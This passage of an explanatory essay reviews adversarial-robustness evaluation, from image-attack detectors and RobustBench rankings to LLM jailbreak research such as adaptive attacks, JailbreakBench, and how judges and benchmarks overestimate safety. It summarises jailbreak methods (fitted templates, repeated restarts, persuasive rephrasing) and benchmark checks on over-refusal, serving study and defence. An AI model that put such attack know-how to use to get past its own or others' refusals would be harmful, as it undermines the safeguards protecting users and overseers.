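| AutoAttack | 0.00 | 11.00 | 4.33 | 0.67 |
| DeepFool | 53.33 | 53.00 | 48.33 | 51.67 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 42.67 | 48.33 | 46.00 | 41.33 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector missed none of AutoAttack's images but about half of those from DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Its published score implies that it also flagged about eight unaltered images for every hundred attacked ones. A second version of the detector, which reads the network's internal values instead of the image, missed 0.33% of AutoAttack's images and 47.00% of DeepFool's on the same dataset.

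The gap is probably due mainly to the size of the changes. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that alters the decision, and a very small one is enough to fool an undefended network. AutoAttack doesn't minimize the change, since RobustBench treats every image within the budget alike. When Lorenz and colleagues cut AutoAttack's budget to 1/255 on the smallest ImageNet pictures, it still fooled the network on 99.67% of them, and the image-based detector now missed 49.00%. The version that reads internal values missed only 6.33%. On CIFAR-10, the smaller budget reduced the attack's own success rate to 56.39%.

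An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can choose a perturbation of only 1/255, so the zero in the table is not the detector's worst case. None of the six attacks was designed to evade the detector, either. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had already examined ten detection methods and concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than researchers had assumed.

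Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason for suspicion. Suppose a detector classifies an image $x$ correctly and, for every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of it, either gives the right class or rejects the image. This detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust at half the distance. Given an altered image $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, the classifier uses the detector's answer if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any image $x'$ that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is one such image, and whatever it finds satisfies

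$$\|x' - x\| \le \|x' - \hat{x}\| + \|\hat{x} - x\| \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The detector's answer for $x'$ is therefore correct. The search would take far too much computation to run, but the argument can still be used to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. One published detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 detection methods Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. He thought the main reason was that the detectors had been tested against fixed attacks, which is also how Lorenz and colleagues tested theirs.

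Their claim about resolution needs a similar correction. AutoAttack's images became easier to detect as image size increased, while DeepFool's did not. A 128 by 128 image has 16 times as many values as a 32 by 32 one, so the same l∞ budget allows a change four times as large in the l2 norm. But RobustBench uses a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, rather than 8/255. At 4/255, the image-based detector missed 27.33%, 19.33% and 17.00% of AutoAttack's images at the three sizes, so detection still improved with size but was far from perfect.

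RobustBench ranks classifiers by how well they withstand attacks. The experiment included no robust classifier, so its results give no reason to doubt that ranking. However, they are a good reason not to use AutoAttack's images as a stand-in for those of an attacker trying to stay hidden.

### Other norms and other budgets

A defense against one kind of small change may do little against another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on 30 robust models under three norms, using 1,000 images for each. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for four of their CIFAR-10 models, identified by first author. The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a budget of 12 lets an attacker turn four whole pixels from black to white.

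| Model | Norm used in training | l∞, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | l∞ | 67.8 | 71.1 | 11.3 |
| Rade | l2 | 44.1 | 77.1 | 43.1 |
| Jiang | l1 | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |
| Maini | l1, l2 and l∞ | 35.5 | 58.9 | 41.3 |

The Wang model does well against l2 perturbations, which it wasn't trained on, but it misclassifies most images when the changes are concentrated on a few pixels. Maini's model, trained against all three norms, avoids this failure but scores much lower under l∞, and would rank near the bottom of RobustBench's best-known leaderboard.

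Croce and Hein have worked on this problem themselves. They extended AutoAttack to the l1 norm, and Croce helped develop attacks that change only a few pixels or add a small patch to the image. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning of Robust Classifiers* (2022), they took models robust under a single norm and trained them for three more passes through the CIFAR-10 data. The best result was just over 51% robust accuracy, counting only images on which the model withstood all three of the l1, l2 and l∞ attacks.

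Scionis and colleagues also object to testing at a single budget. When they varied it, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places in the ranking under l2, and all ten ImageNet defenses moved by at least two under l∞. They propose ranking models by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, divided by the area for an imaginary model that does as well on each image as whichever model in the pool does best on that image.

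Their figures suggest that RobustBench's main ranking is more stable than this implies. Under l∞ on CIFAR-10, ranking models by the whole curve gives almost the same order as AutoAttack at 8/255. One pair of neighbours swaps places, and a model by Gowal and colleagues rises from third to first. It scores 66.5% at 8/255, slightly below the two leaders' 67.8%, but is evidently more robust to larger perturbations. Much of the reordering under l2 seems to come from models trained for other norms, such as the Jiang model, which is 14th at the usual budget and third by whole curve. RobustBench lists models under the norm they were trained for, so its l2 ranking would exclude these. The study's four l2-trained models keep their order, except for two that AutoAttack separates by only 0.1 points.

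The index also has a weakness, because it counts budgets up to the point where every model fails on every image, and many images attacked with the largest budgets may no longer show their original class.

### What RobustBench's creators say, and the fog example

Croce and colleagues claim that lp robustness is necessary, though not sufficient. This makes sense for anyone who wants a model to withstand all changes that preserve an image's content, because nearly all small lp perturbations do preserve it. It is less obvious for a company whose attackers will always find an easier method. The paper also lists uses unrelated to attackers. For example, robust networks can be easier to interpret and can be a better starting point for training on a new task. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score "does not guarantee the safety" of a model in real use, because lp perturbations and the natural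 corruptions that RobustBench also covers may not represent all realistic threats.

In 2021 RobustBench's creators named four candidates for new leaderboards: sparse changes and patches, several lp norms at once, corruptions chosen by an attacker, and a broad set of changes absent from the model's training. The project's later description still names only l∞, l2 and common corruptions. Scionis and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no available benchmark covered sparse changes. The creators also considered a standard test for defenses that adapt while they classify, but Croce's own study of such defenses did not produce one. In May 2022 the creators did add more realistic corruptions for ImageNet, based on the three-dimensional geometry of the scene.

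The corruption leaderboards involve no attacker. They measure average accuracy on images with effects such as fog, at several levels of severity. The project page uses fog to show that lp robustness does not always carry over to such corruptions. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog, Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly. Three l∞-robust models scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%, and the highest of these scores came from the model with the lowest robust accuracy of the three.

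A common explanation is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out. Adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions. In the RobustBench paper, models with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted images and on photographs from other sources. Still, someone choosing a model for a camera that has to work in fog would do better to test it in fog than to rely on these overall results.

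## What Croce did differently with language models

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study attackers who can change an input however they like. Research on language models has moved in that direction. Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. As a postdoctoral researcher at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, Croce co-wrote two papers on jailbreaks in 2024. One reports attacks fitted to each model, and the other sets up a public benchmark that has no standard attack.

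### Why the image test does not carry over

Both papers define the attacker's task in the same way. Given a harmful request $R$, the attacker must

$$\text{find a text } P \ \text{ such that } \ \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), R) = \text{yes},$$

where $\mathrm{LLM}(P)$ is the model's response to $P$, and the judge decides whether that response fulfils the request. Unlike the definition of an adversarial example, this one contains no budget $\epsilon$, and a judgment takes the place of a known correct class.

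Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why the budget has no obvious replacement. Swapping a cat for a dog in an image changes the right answer, so an attack is interesting only if the picture stays close to the original, and an lp norm is a rough way to ensure that. A chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user writes, so there is no original text to stay close to. Researchers also lack an agreed rule for excluding trivial cases, such as a user who supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

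Success is also harder to judge. An adversarial image proves that a classifier can fail, but the evidence for a jailbreak depends on how reliable the judge is. Most researchers use other language models as judges, and their verdicts can differ widely. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave 6,840 suspected jailbreaks to judge models from five companies. The most lenient judge rated 20.0% of the responses harmful, and the strictest 66.5%.

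Finally, text is hard to search because a word can only be swapped for another word, whereas a pixel value can change slightly along a gradient. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that this removes a check that works for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture, so a failure means something is wrong with the evaluation. Attacks on language models already have an unlimited budget and often fail, so a failure may mean only that the attack was weak. Both papers first appeared in February 2025, when human experts still found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents wrote stronger attack algorithms, which suggests that this gap has narrowed.

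### Attacks fitted to each model

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and others. They used 50 harmful requests, had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 10, and counted only a 10 as a success. The headline success rate was 100% for almost every model, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and 96% for GPT-4 Turbo.

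The table compares their fitted attacks with a single prompt template, a fixed text into which they inserted each request. They had tuned the template on GPT-3.5 Turbo. All figures are success rates in per cent, and some of the earlier results come from tests that used different requests and judges.

| Model | Best earlier result | Fixed template | Fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94 | 100 | 100 |
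| GPT-4 Turbo | 59 | 28 | 96 |
| Gemma-7B | none | 20 | 100 |
| R2D2 | 61 | 8 | 100 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 92 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | none | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | none | 0 | 100 |

R2D2 shows how a fixed test can make a vulnerable model look nearly immune. Its developers had adversarially trained it against one well-known attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which then succeeded only 6% of the time. The combination of methods that broke every Llama model reached 12%, but an approach chosen because R2D2 was sensitive to it reached 100%.

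Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that "no single approach worked sufficiently well across all target LLMs" and that even a large collection of fixed attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. The first finding alone does not rule out a standard test, since no single part of AutoAttack works on every image classifier either. The results on GPT-4o are stronger evidence against such a test, because the default template failed completely and adding the team's automated search hardly helped. The team had to write a new template for GPT-4o, and a collection of attacks assembled beforehand would not have contained it.

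The success rates depend on a generous definition of success. The attacks could restart several times on the same request, and up to 100 times against Claude 2.1. GPT-4, as the judge, also wrongly counted several of Claude 2.1's responses as jailbreaks. The team acknowledges that even a response with a score of 10 might not help a criminal. However, other judges also gave near-perfect rates for almost all the models.

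These results are now dated. Franco tested three newer Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges agreed. Two families of automated attack, run in full on all three models, together succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. The last figure may partly reflect a change in the model that wrote the attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request, tested on the two older models, worked in less than 0.2% of attempts.

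One of the two attack families, which rephrases a request persuasively, once succeeded on 46% of requests to Llama-2-Chat-7B in a single run. Against the newer models it succeeded on between 0.42% and 7.63%. The requests and judges differ, but the drop is large enough to suggest real progress against general-purpose attacks. It is weaker evidence of progress against attacks designed for a specific model. Franco calls the most successful attacks adaptive because they rewrite a prompt after each refusal, but nobody designed them for these models.

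### A benchmark without a standard attack

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built by twelve researchers. Five of them, including Croce, had created RobustBench, and a sixth was Tramèr, the critic of fixed attacks. The team based the leaderboard on RobustBench's code but made different choices about what to standardize.

| | RobustBench | JailbreakBench |
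|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Images with known classes | 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones |
| Limit on the attacker | lp budget | No limit on the wording or length of the prompt |
| Sign of success | Wrong class | A judge model calls the response harmful |
| Standard attack | AutoAttack | None |
| Defenses accepted | Only those AutoAttack can test reliably | Any, with a warning if they refuse too much |
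| Main result | Robust accuracy of each model | Success rate of each attack on each model and defense |
| Public archive | Models | Prompts, responses and verdicts |

The 100 harmful requests cover ten kinds of misuse, and 55 of them are new. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one request asks for a plan for a fake charity, and its counterpart asks about businesses that have misused donations. The counterparts show whether a defense stops jailbreaks by refusing everything, and the benchmark flags any defense that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. RobustBench needs no such check, because a classifier has to give every image a class.

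To choose a judge, the team had three experts label 200 responses to jailbreak prompts and added 100 harmless examples. The team then compared six automatic judges with these labels. Llama-3-70B matched the labels in 90.7% of cases, GPT-4 in 90.3%, and a search for set phrases in 56.0%. The team chose Llama-3-70B because its weights are public, so its owner cannot change it without anyone noticing. It labeled 11.6% of the harmless responses as harmful and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. Attacks and defenses are not allowed to use this judge, which makes it harder to overfit to its mistakes.

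*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a later paper co-written by Schwinn, argues that this common way of checking judges ignores how much responses vary between the models under attack. A judge that agrees with experts on one set of responses may do worse on another. JailbreakBench's archive helps because anyone can run a better judge on the stored responses.

The archive also allows comparisons that were previously very difficult. An earlier paper reported that GCG succeeded on 54% of requests to Llama-2-Chat-7B. In JailbreakBench the figure is 3%, which Chao and colleagues attribute mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. With a difference that large, comparing success rates from separate papers is of little use.

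JailbreakBench leaves the choice of attack open because its creators expect attacks "to potentially differ for different defenses". They write that a proper test of an added defense should use adaptive attacks. Reusing prompts that worked on the undefended model gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They acknowledge that their own first results for defenses came from reused prompts, so those results probably overstate how robust the defenses are.

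Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion's results for undefended models show why they did not choose a standard attack. Three older attacks succeeded on 69% to 90% of requests to the model Vicuna but on at most 3% of requests to Llama 2. Their own attack succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama 2. A standard test using only the three older attacks would have rated Llama 2 as almost perfectly robust.

The drawback of this openness is that a low success rate may just mean nobody has tried hard enough, which was RobustBench's objection to relying on adaptive attacks. JailbreakBench also depends on people continuing to submit results. Hugging Face's *JailbreakBench* page dates the last update of the requests to September 2024, and the four models in the original framework are long out of date.

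MLCommons, an industry consortium, has returned to a fixed set of attacks but keeps it secret, partly to prevent overfitting. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran eleven known kinds of attack on eight open-weight models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. For the three smallest models the average increase was about 21 percentage points, which implies that the other five hardly changed on average.

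Three of those five even gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell whether these models resisted the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. They also found that their judge models tended to label safe responses unsafe. Keeping the attacks secret makes it harder to build a defense around the test, but it also means that only approved reviewers can check them. A secret attack is also no better adapted to a new model than a public one.

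### Smaller problems or real ones

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, doubt that the field can measure its progress at all. They list seven difficulties that language models have created or made worse, six of which affect jailbreaks. One is that companies update their models without notice, so researchers can't repeat earlier tests on the same system. They warn that a decade of work on vaguer problems may achieve no more than the past decade of work on robustness to small lp perturbations, a clearly defined problem that remains largely unsolved.

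Schwinn and colleagues agree with much of this diagnosis and propose studying smaller problems. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. Or they could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a certain hidden text. A working attack is then certain to exist, so a search that finds nothing has failed. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea when they planted adversarial examples in an image classifier. Schwinn's team also wants more public leaderboards, more work on open models, and reviewers who discourage attacks without public code.

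The two teams agree more than their titles suggest. Rando and colleagues also recommend small, formal problems for scientific work, and give lp perturbations as the example to follow. But they think demonstrating an attack on a vague problem can be worthwhile if the potential harm is clear, and they ask researchers to say whether a paper is meant as scientific work or as a demonstration of an attack.

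Gilmer's objection to lp perturbations would also apply to smaller problems. Schwinn and colleagues concede that simplified tests can create a false sense of security, and that people, not automated attacks, found some of the simplest jailbreaks. A test based on slurs or a hidden key would be a good way to compare attack algorithms, but passing it would be weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

Schwinn's team also expected high costs to deter outsiders from re-testing published defenses, though researchers had re-tested more than 50 earlier ones. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that twelve published defenses for language models failed under adaptive attacks.

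### Croce on carrying the lessons over

Croce himself stresses continuity with his work on images. In the abstract for a talk in Aalto University's *CS Special Seminar*, he described his image benchmark as a way for researchers to track progress and thereby speed it up. He added that techniques from image classification "can be effectively applied" to make multimodal models more robust, and gave as examples CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. Both take images as input, so an attacker can again make small changes to pixel values. He does not make the same claim about text jailbreaks in the abstract.

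When Croce joined Aalto University, its profile of him, *The research puzzle of when humans and AI don't see eye to eye*, reported that he was keen to extend his benchmark work to generative AI, though it did not quote him on this. He has since co-written OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, and lists jailbreaks among his current interests.

He does not say in these statements whether language models have changed his mind about standard tests. Most plausibly, he has applied his earlier position to a field that lacks a reliable standard attack, as he had already done in his 2022 study of test-time defenses. JailbreakBench standardizes the requests, the judge and the records, but leaves open the attack, which nobody knows how to specify in advance. Its creators expect to revisit this choice as the "rules of the game" become clearer.

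There is some evidence of a real change, since RobustBench's creators preferred reliable scores to accepting every defense, and JailbreakBench's creators made the opposite choice. But they may have had no alternative, because a leaderboard restricted to language models with a dependable standard attack would have been empty.
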